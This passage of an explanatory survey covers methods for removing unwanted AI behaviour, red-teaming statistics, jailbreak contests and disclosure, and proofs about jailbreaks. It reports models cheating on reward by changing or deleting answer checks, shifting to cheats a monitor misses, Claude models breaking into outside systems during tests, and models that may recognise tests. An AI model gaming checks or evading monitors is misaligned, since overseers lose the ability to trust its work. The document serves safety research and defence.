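Gradient routing can also apply to a model's tendencies. Cloud and colleagues trained a simulated agent to walk to diamonds and avoid ghosts on a small grid. The training program could identify the square the agent reached in only some cases, and the agent had information about which cases those were. Ordinary training taught the agent to avoid ghosts when the program could identify the square and to head for nearby ghosts when it could not. The researchers then routed the two behaviours to separate modules and used only the diamond module. With 5% of squares observed, this did about as well as the other methods did with 30%.

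*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models that cheat for reward. The method adds two sets of units to a finished model, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor checks each attempt at a task. If it detects cheating, only the deletable units learn from that attempt; otherwise, both sets do. Detection does not change the reward, so the model gains no extra reward by cheating in ways the monitor misses. The kept units also train alone on separate tasks that offer no way to cheat.

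In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles and also returned the code that checked its answers, so it could cheat by changing the check. The monitor could detect only one way of doing this, replacing the check with one that every answer passes. When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor detected, the model stopped using that method, but in about 26% of attempts it deleted part of the check instead. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest.

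With routing, the complete model used the detectable trick in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the second set of units, it almost never cheated in any way, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When they trained both sets on everything and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so deletion alone does not explain the result.

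Part of this success may have come from the choice of monitor. The model found the detectable trick early, and the other tricks then offered no extra reward, so it never learned them. A monitor that missed the easiest trick might do worse. In some smaller experiments, though, the models used undetectable tricks during training, and routing still reduced their use.

In the largest test, Qwen3-32B learned to imitate coding agents from transcripts. Half of the transcripts contained cheating, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When instructed to cheat, the routed model cheated on none of 99 new tasks, while the original model and one trained only on honest transcripts each cheated on about 30%. Without the instruction, models trained with most methods cheated on less than about 5% of tasks, so routing had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

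Oddly, the routed model cheated less than one that had never trained on cheating. The kept units may have learned to counteract the deletable ones on honest transcripts, and continued to push the model away from cheating after the deletion. In that case, the method would have suppressed a tendency that the original model already had. The main experiments measured how often the models cheated, not how quickly they would relearn to cheat, so they don't show whether this happened.

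### Copying a model's outputs into a new one

Filtering and routing happen during pretraining, so they can't be applied to a model that already exists. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) start from a finished model but rebuild much of it. An experiment with small models motivated this approach. They trained one model on English and another on English and Korean, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were almost identical. When they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster. But a model trained from random weights to imitate the English model learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did.

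The two imitators had nearly the same outputs, but only one still had knowledge of Korean in its weights. This suggests that a developer could remove unwanted knowledge by first suppressing it with an ordinary unlearning method, then training a new model from random weights to imitate the suppressed model. The new model learns only from the outputs, so knowledge that no longer affects them does not carry over. Companies already use this kind of copying, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper models.

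Training a complete new model is expensive. Lee and colleagues found that they could damage the old one instead and use distillation to repair it:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβ*N*

Here θ stands for the suppressed model's weights, *N* for random numbers and β for the scale of the noise. α controls how much of the old model to destroy. At α = 0.2, each weight keeps 80% of its value before the noise is added, and at α = 1 nothing of the old model is left. Higher values made the unwanted knowledge harder to relearn, but the repair took longer. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as perfect filtering, took 60–80% as much computation and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

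The method worked less well on Gemma 2 2B, a publicly released model. It made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by nearly 5%. Other methods made roughly the same trade-off. The researchers repaired the model with only 0.015% as much text as it was originally trained on. They expect a company with more data and computation to do better, which is plausible but untested.

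### Refusal with several pathways

Coalson and Hong plan to give a model several independent refusal pathways. They call this fail-closed alignment, after safety systems that shut when something breaks. Their training runs the same four steps ten times.

1. Search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. Add it to the list of directions found so far.
3. Remove every direction on the list from the activations whenever the model processes a harmful request.
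4. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

The removal in step 3 is

***h***′ = ***h*** − *QQ*ᵀ***h***

where ***h*** is the list of activations and the columns of *Q* are directions at right angles that cover everything on the list. Since the model can't use any pathway found earlier, it has to develop a new one. The training used 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones.

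The researchers tested five models with six published attacks. Three of the attacks adapted to each defended model. GCG and AutoDAN did this by searching automatically using the model's internals, and PAIR did it by using another language model to revise the request. PAP and FlipAttack rewrite requests in a fixed way, and the sixth attack is a collection of jailbreaks written by people. The final column covers 50 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

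| Model | Average attack success, before and after (%) | Most successful attack afterwards (%) | Harmless requests answered, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2 → 1.0 | PAIR, 4.0 | 72 → 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9 → 0.5 | PAIR, 1.5 | 98 → 92 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9 → 1.1 | GCG, 3.0 | 98 → 88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5 → 4.6 | FlipAttack, 21.5 | 100 → 76 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5 → 1.1 | FlipAttack, 3.0 | 94 → 96 |

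The new method averaged 1.6% across all five models, against 2.1% for latent adversarial training, a difference that could be due to chance. Its models also answered more of the harmless requests, which is a clearer advantage. However, Llama 2 and the larger Gemma became much more reluctant to answer harmless requests that sound alarming.

The pathways seem to back one another up. When the researchers removed all ten directions from the trained Llama 3 model, its compliance with plain harmful requests rose only from 0% to 1%. They also trained a version in which each round removed only the newest direction. That model developed several refusal directions too, but removing all of them raised its compliance to 97%. Having many pathways is therefore not enough, and training has to make each one work without the others. The later rounds' contribution is less clear, since only the first five directions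 were noticeably active on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suspect that the rest of the mechanism does not consist of directions. They did not test reasoning models, and none of the six attacks retrained the model.

Deliberately distributing refusal makes it harder to remove, but the same redundancy can also protect an unwanted behaviour. A developer who keeps blocking one way of producing that behaviour, while training still rewards it, does much the same thing by accident. This is roughly what happened when Ward and colleagues penalised one way of cheating and the model learned another.

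### What the developer needs to know beforehand

The methods differ most in what they require and when:

| Method | What the developer needs | When | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | A way to find nearly all the relevant text | Before pretraining | Nobody can use the missing knowledge |
| Gradient routing | Labels for part of the text, or a monitor that detects some of the behaviour | Before the model learns it | Slightly slower training, sometimes lower performance |
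| Distillation after unlearning | Examples of the unwanted knowledge | Any time | Much of the computation of a new model |
| Several refusal pathways | Examples of requests to refuse | Any time | More refusals of harmless requests |

Developers usually receive jailbreak reports after releasing a model, when it is too late to filter its training data or route its gradients. They could still use distillation to remove the knowledge that a jailbreak exposed, but they would be unlikely to pay for it after every report. These methods make more sense for a few subjects that developers know in advance are dangerous, such as virology.

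A disposition such as deception is harder to deal with than a subject. Filtering it out of the training data would be difficult because stories, histories and court reports are full of lies, and a model needs to understand lying to recognise it. Training in several pathways made refusal harder to disable, but refusal was the only behaviour Coalson and Hong tested. The same method might work for honesty, though someone would first have to find directions that control it.

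Distillation might remove a deceptive habit that appears only after a secret trigger, if the trigger never occurs in the text used to train the new model. But if the old model deceives in the outputs that the new one imitates, the new one will learn to deceive too. Lee and colleagues tested distillation on languages, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge, so their results don't show how well it would remove a deceptive habit.

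Gradient routing has the best evidence, because cheating for reward is itself a disposition and often involves deceiving whoever checks the work. It still needs a monitor that catches some of the deception. The deletion removes the rest only if the lies the monitor misses depend on the same weights as the lies it catches. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when they don't, and their monitors were simple rules with known blind spots. A capable model's most successful lies may have little in common with the ones a monitor detects.

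## What does red-teaming show about the weaknesses that remain?

A developer who has patched a model, put a filter around it or trained it so that a skill can be deleted still needs to know which weaknesses remain. Developers usually look for them by red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that make a system fail. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search shows only that those testers did not find one with the methods and time they had.

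A search that finds no weaknesses is still evidence about those that remain. The strength of that evidence depends on how the testers chose their inputs, and it is easiest to calculate when they chose them at random.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

If a system fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent trials all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

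(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Three thousand trials without a failure indicate a failure rate below about 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in that many trials more than 95% of the time.

A failure rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly 1,000 failures a day at a service that handles a million requests a day. To lower the upper bound on failures to one a day, the developer would need three million trials without a failure.

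The trials also have to be independent. Testers often start from a few harmful requests and have a language model write many versions of each. If they test 100 versions of each of 30 requests, and all the versions of a request pass or fail together, they have effectively run 30 trials rather than 3,000. The bound then rises from 0.1% to about 9.5%. Most test sets fall between full independence and full dependence, so a large number of prompts can make the result look more precise than it is.

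Even with independent trials, the bound covers only inputs that come from the same source as the test prompts. A clean result on 3,000 questions in English gives no bound for questions in Welsh, or for prompts from attackers, who don't choose them at random. A model that fails on one prompt in a billion will pass almost any random test, but somebody who knows that prompt can use it every time.

### From one attempt to a hundred

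Most leading models sometimes fail when testers attack them, so testers can measure their failure rate rather than only put a bound on it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The table shows its results for two OpenAI models and one Google model from November 2026. Like the earlier calculation for Fable 5's filter, the figures for 100 attempts assume that every attempt has the same independent chance of success.

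| Model | Chemical: one attempt (%) | Chemical: 100 attempts (%) | Biological: one attempt (%) | Biological: 100 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 76 | 2.9 | 95 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 90 | 3.3 | 97 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 99.7 | 6.2 | 99.8 |

Real attempts are not independent, so the 76% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons could be too high or too low. If 1.4% of the attacks work every time and the rest never do, somebody who repeats one randomly chosen attack 100 times has only a 1.4% chance of success. An attacker who improves the attack after each refusal may do better than 76%. Once an attack has worked, the attacker will reuse it, and most later attempts may succeed.

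Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026 is good evidence that attackers' chances of success vary widely. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. If each message had had an independent 2.8% chance, anyone who sent 200, far fewer than the average of about 1,260, would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. But only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, did, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Many of the others probably gave up early, but differences in skill and the reuse of successful attacks probably explain much of the gap, so the average rate is a poor guide to what a particular attacker can do.

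### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of practical size but will appear once millions of people use the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for forecasting these failures from a small sample. Even a prompt that the model refuses in every trial has some small probability of getting a harmful answer, called the prompt's elicitation probability. For a particular harmful text, a researcher can calculate this by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token, without waiting for the model to write the text.

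The forecast takes five steps.

1. Collect a sample of prompts, perhaps 1,000, from the same source as the prompts the model will receive after release.
2. Find the elicitation probability *p* of each prompt.
3. Convert the ten highest probabilities into scores, using −ln(−ln *p*).
4. Fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is, such as one in 100 or one in 1,000.
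5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

A straight line on this scale means that −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the developer measures the first two probabilities and forecasts the others.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
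| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

The first two probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. In the forecast, it shrinks by another third at each step, to about −2.7 and then −1.8. A developer who saw no failures among 1,000 prompts would learn from this that a larger set of similar prompts will probably contain one that causes failures fairly often.

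The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. They tested the assumption by requesting instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst among as many as 90,000.

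The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was roughly a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. In a smaller test on complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt would work in more than half of its trials.

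Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of *n* prompts once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The chance that at least one harmful prompt works can be high even if no single prompt is likely to. If 500,000 prompts are each tried once, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is over 99%. A patch that blocks only the worst prompt would hardly change this.

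The method assumes that the prompts people send after release resemble those in the sample. That is reasonable for ordinary users who ask much the same things from month to month, but a forecast based on past jailbreaks cannot account for techniques invented later. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who did not adapt to the model, and never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in prompts, whereas large services handle billions a day. They point out that searching directly for the worst prompt may find failures too rare to matter, or miss important ones by looking in the wrong place.

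A developer can also apply the method to live traffic. Unlike a count of failures, the highest elicitation probability seen so far would give some warning before the first harmful answer.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, hopes to estimate how often rare failures happen without needing even one prompt that causes them. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), the center's researchers want to track the structure that training adds to a model and use it to calculate how often the model would fail catastrophically on a given kind of input. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate. The method is still a research plan, and developers can't yet use it to check a patch.

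### What two teams both missed

If two teams look for weaknesses separately, the overlap between their finds gives some idea of how much they both missed. Ecologists count fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and seeing how many turn up in the next. The estimate is

total ≈ (first team's finds × second team's finds) ÷ finds in common

Suppose one team finds 40 weaknesses, another finds 30, and 12 are the same. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%, so it has probably found about 30% of all the weaknesses. The estimated total is therefore 30 ÷ 0.30 = 100. Together the teams have found 58, so about 42 remain.

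This works only if all weaknesses are about equally easy to find and one team finding a weakness does not make the other more likely to find it. Jailbreaks violate both conditions. Suppose a model has 50 easy weaknesses, each of which a team finds 80% of the time, and 1,000 hard ones, each of which a team finds 1% of the time. Each team will find about 40 easy ones and 10 hard ones. They will have about 32 in common, nearly all easy, so the estimated total is 50 × 50 ÷ 32 ≈ 78. The teams have found 68 between them, so they conclude that they missed about 10, when they missed more than 980.

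Teams that read the same papers and use the same software will find even more of the same weaknesses, which lowers the estimate further. The overlap also depends on what counts as one weakness, which is hard to decide because ten prompts that get past a model's refusals might have ten causes or one. The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning. If two teams find almost entirely different weaknesses, many more probably remain, but a large overlap can simply mean that both teams looked in the same places.

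Anthropic's search of its own records is a real case of complete overlap. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns Claude models that broke into real outside systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, in which Anthropic found a fourth incident in August 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

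The formula would give a total of 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4, with nothing missed. The second search was much wider than the first, but it first filtered transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that had them. The first search had also relied on an AI agent. Both searches could have missed an incident that left no such signs or that Claude failed to recognise as serious. The assessment also leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

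### "Every system" and "none found"

The best-known red-teaming results seem to contradict each other. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. In July 2026, FAR.AI attacked four leading models and found no universal jailbreak in two of them.

The AISI result applies to expert attackers with plenty of time. On biological misuse, AISI's testers took 10 minutes to break one leading system and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break another released six months later. That is a real improvement, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

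The comparison is partly between using an old attack and inventing a new one, because the technique that broke the first system was already public. The 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent discovering it. Similarly, only the first attacker has to spend the seven hours. If the new technique leaks before the developer fixes the weakness, the next attacker may need only minutes.

Two systems are also too few to establish a trend for all models. Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, reported that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. On comparable requests, recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. More capable models were not much harder to break. In data from a public contest, scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation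 in resistance to attack. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into safeguards, which gives some support to the view that patching is worthwhile.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI estimated how much money, rather than how many hours, an attacker would need to find a universal attack. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic components, wrote software that recombined these into new attacks, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the four models. Their estimate assumes that the attacker uses the same software.

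| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyber attacks, $58 for an attack that worked in every domain |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a lower bound and applies only to this software. FAR.AI describes the result as "not a certificate of safety". It held some attacks back and assumed an attacker who makes little effort. On some models, an expert who learned from what worked could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

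So AISI and FAR.AI can both be right. They tested different models and used different methods. AISI used experts who kept going until they succeeded, while FAR.AI used software that combined known techniques. An expert may also need only a few hours to find an attack that would cost far more than $14,000 to find with this software.

On August 3, 2026, five days after FAR.AI published its results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that somebody had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had held, to help with cyber attacks. Gleave heads FAR.AI, so he had no reason to play down its result. That result is still correct, because FAR.AI's software had not found the jailbreak. But the discovery shows that when one search finds no jailbreak, that is little evidence of what a different search would find.

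Fable 5 withstood the same test, although Amazon's researchers had found a narrower bypass in June. Gray Swan's November contest counted any single successful message as a break, and every model it ranked failed sometimes. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and in 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. These rates are not comparable with the earlier results, because a single successful message is a much weaker break than a technique that works on most requests.

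### Testing again after every change

Each of these figures describes one version of a system, and an update can bring an old failure back, as the new season's scripts did at the theatre. Software developers guard against this with regression tests. They save every input that caused a fault and rerun them all after each change.

The same practice is useful for language models and takes little effort, but the tests must be repeated more often. Suppose a model fails on 1% of a set of saved jailbreaks and an update doubles this to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the developer needs about 2,300 trials before the update and 2,300 after. A developer who runs each saved prompt once will notice if a patch has stopped working altogether, but will probably miss one that has become somewhat weaker.

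Saved prompts also lose their value as tests if developers train on them. A model that has learned to refuse those exact prompts will pass whether or not it refuses similar ones. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some variants of each failure out of training and periodically writing new ones. Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private for the same reason.

Even a well-maintained set of regression tests covers only failures that someone has already found. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) uses fixed tests to measure known risks, and adds monitoring during training and use and audits in which people try to expose bad behaviour. Each method can catch problems that the others miss.

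The tests also have to cover the system as people really use it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first released models with biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025 but did not run the classifiers on its contractors' traffic until April 2026. No number of attacks on the public service would have revealed this gap, because the classifiers were running there. Finding it required checking where the classifiers were switched on.

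### Paying and hearing from outsiders

A developer's own testers tend to share methods and assumptions, so they tend to miss the same things. Bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report, bring in people who search differently. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes since September 2024, in 19 contests covering 147 models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have also welcomed bounties, comparing them to the programmes that help make ordinary software more secure.

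A bounty improves security only if the developer can act on the reports it receives. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* summarises the two agencies' advice that a company should have mature procedures for managing security and handling reports before offering one. Otherwise the company may mishandle reported bypasses, and a researcher who gets no answer may publish the method.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that in August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic had a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply to join and sign agreements that could keep them silent indefinitely, even about weaknesses the company had fixed. Anthropic's separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 did not pay, but anyone could report to it without such an agreement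 and tell other affected companies.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI told researchers to report problems with its models by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed it a report of a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

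The secrecy matters because jailbreaks often work on more than one company's models. If an agreement stops a researcher from telling a second company about a weakness, that company's models can remain vulnerable after the first company has fixed its own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to restrict these agreements to dangerous details and let researchers describe their work after a fix. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company at once and publish how long each fix took. A coordination centre called CERT/CC has done something similar for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. The tool is new, and developers can still ignore the reports it sends them.

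### When discoveries become rarer

When a developer keeps testing and patching a model, a fall in the number of new weaknesses found each month is good news only if people are still searching as hard as before. Suppose researchers report 24 jailbreaks in January and 6 in June. If they spent 1,200 hours searching in January and 300 in June, they found one every 50 hours in both months, and the model is no harder to break. The number of public reports can also fall because more researchers have signed non-disclosure agreements.

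If the effort is constant, a falling rate does show that weaknesses are becoming harder to find by the methods in use. A calculation devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough idea of what is left:

chance that the next successful attack is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all successful attacks so far

If testers have recorded 500 successful attacks, and 10 of those are each the only one of their kind, about 2% of further successes should be of a kind nobody has recorded. That 2% could come from a few kinds or from thousands of very rare ones, so the estimate doesn't show how many kinds remain. The estimate also assumes that future attackers will search the same way the testers did.

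That assumption fails when somebody invents a better method, as Nasr and colleagues showed with their adaptive attacks. Davies says attackers at AISI have also developed more sophisticated methods whenever the defenders made progress. A period with few discoveries may therefore end suddenly, but it still has some value while it lasts, because people who rely on published methods will usually fail.

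### Would the tests detect a misaligned model?

Searching for jailbreaks is easier in one respect than searching for misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies in a model that its developer did not intend. A tester who gets instructions for a weapon knows that the attack has worked. A misaligned model might behave well throughout a test and badly elsewhere, so the value of a clean result depends on how likely a misaligned model would be to pass:

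chance of misalignment after a pass = *mq* ÷ (*mq* + 1 − *m*)

Here *m* is the chance of misalignment before the test, and *q* is the chance that a misaligned model would pass. For simplicity, the formula assumes that a well-behaved model always passes. If *m* is 10% and *q* is 5%, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 0.6%. If *q* is 90%, a pass lowers it only to 9.1%, so the developer learns almost nothing from the test.

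Developers can try to estimate *q* by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether their testers catch them. If the testers catch 18 out of 20, *q* is about 10% for faults of that kind. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, citing evidence including its experience with earlier models, training processes designed to produce misalignment, and direct tests of the current models. Anthropic concludes that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment that affected a model's behaviour everywhere. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. The distinction is sensible because a test is much more likely to catch a fault that shows in every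 context than one that shows in a few. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report, published in August, rates the overall risk as low, up from very low in February.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already assessed an earlier version of this argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR accepted that the risk from the models of that time was low, but warned that the tests might miss misaligned reasoning.

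The newer review is more critical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed, so they thought *q* in the formula might be large. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

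Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's internal report fairly lightly and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because the safeguards or the alignment training had worked. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, even if the tests continue to find nothing.

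## Could a model be proved free of jailbreaks?

A clean test result is evidence only about inputs like the ones the testers tried. A mathematical proof could in principle cover every input, and anyone who demands safeguards that nobody can circumvent is in effect asking for one. For a language model, the statement to prove would look something like this:

for every prompt *x* in *X*, the probability that the model's answer is in *H* is at most *p*

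Here *X* is the set of allowed prompts and *H* is the set of harmful answers. The limit *p* must be above zero because a language model normally gives every string of words some probability above zero. The developer would need exact definitions of *X* and *H*, and a way to reason about every prompt in *X* without testing each one.

### Proofs about ordinary software

For some ordinary software, developers can now meet all of these requirements. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that these took a few weeks. Each proof shows that a particular test program will exit normally,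 without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. Rocq, a separate proof checker, verified the proofs.

The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all. A proof can cover every input without testing each one, because it is derived from the code. Once the programmer has corrected the line that checks chair orders, it rejects any quantity below one, so every later line receives a quantity of at least one, whatever the customer typed. A language model has no comparable line that checks for harm, so a proof about its answers would have to show how billions of multiplications together determine whether an answer is harmful, though none of them deals with harm on its own.

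Defining harm may be even harder. A crash means the same thing in any program, but whether an explanation of a software flaw is harmful depends on who is asking and what they could find elsewhere, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. A developer could get an exact definition by letting a safety classifier decide which answers count as harmful. But that definition would include all of the classifier's mistakes, and the proof would show only that the model rarely gives answers the classifier would flag.

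Even software proofs have this limitation. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a checked proof covers only its specification and its model of the program. Claude's proofs, for example, assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux, and they don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs. Tolmach and Klaus write that, as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove.

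### A small weight on unwanted behaviour

Other researchers have tried to prove the opposite, that jailbreaks must exist. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two components:

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

*P* stands for the probabilities the model gives to different texts. *P*₋ is a component that behaves badly, *P*₊ is one that behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Safety training makes α small. But a prompt that the bad component is more likely to produce than the good one is evidence for the bad component, so it increases that component's weight.

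Suppose the theatre's model writes letters in the manner of one of two clerks, a courteous one and a rude one, and the rude clerk has a weight of one in a million. Suppose also that each sentence in the rude style is *e*², or about 7.4, times as probable from the rude clerk as from the courteous one. After *n* such sentences, the odds in favour of the rude clerk are

odds = α ÷ (1 − α) × *e*^(β*n*)

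where β, here 2, measures how easy the clerks are to tell apart. The last column of the table shows what happens if a patch makes the rude clerk a million times rarer.

| Sentences in the rude style | Weight of the rude clerk, α = 1 in a million | Weight after the patch, α = 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000000001% |
| 7 | 55% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.05% |
| 14 | over 99.99% | 59% |
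| 17 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

The patch only doubles the number of sentences needed to make the rude clerk the more likely of the two. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues guarantees a prompt that brings out the bad behaviour, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

where ε is the remaining gap between the model's behaviour and the bad component's. With ε = 0.01, this gives about 10 sentences before the patch and 17 after it. Generating 1,000 answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one adds ln 1,000 to the sum, which is another three or four sentences.

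If α is zero, the odds stay at zero however long the prompt is. The theorem therefore applies to a patch that suppresses a behaviour but leaves α above zero, and not to one that removes the behaviour entirely. Ordinary testing cannot distinguish the two, because a behaviour with a weight of one in a million would also be expected to produce 3,000 clean trials. A model that was never trained on the theatre's password might still produce "marigold" by chance or repeat it from a prompt, but it has no component that has learned the password and could reveal it to somebody who doesn't know it.

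The theorem assumes that the bad component keeps behaving badly after any prompt, that its text remains distinguishable from the good component's at every length, and that the attacker can enter a long enough prompt. The first assumption fails for a model that occasionally misbehaves but reliably corrects itself in the next sentence, because such a model has no component that stays bad. Qi and colleagues moved a model in this direction by training it to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every model with some chance of a harmful answer has a jailbreak, though Wolf and colleagues summarise it in nearly those terms.

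They tested the idea on a safety-trained Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. Nobody knows how to extract a model's real components, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used it in place of *P*₋. From the copy's probabilities, they estimated that about three sentences would be enough to change the original model's behaviour, and it did change at about that point. A standing instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The estimated β was five times larger for the safety-trained model than for the base model. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, which would cancel some of the benefit.

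### Harmful text in the training data

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, start from the training data. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is what it is about, and a query, which is how it asks. Their first result is a PAC-Bayesian bound, a type of guarantee about how well a model that has learned from a sample will do on new examples. With high probability,

average error on harmful prompts ≤ (training error + ϱ) ÷ *h*

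where *h* is the share of harmful concepts among the prompts in the training data. Error here means the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The term ϱ allows for the gap between training examples and new ones:

ϱ = √[(*K* + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2*n*]

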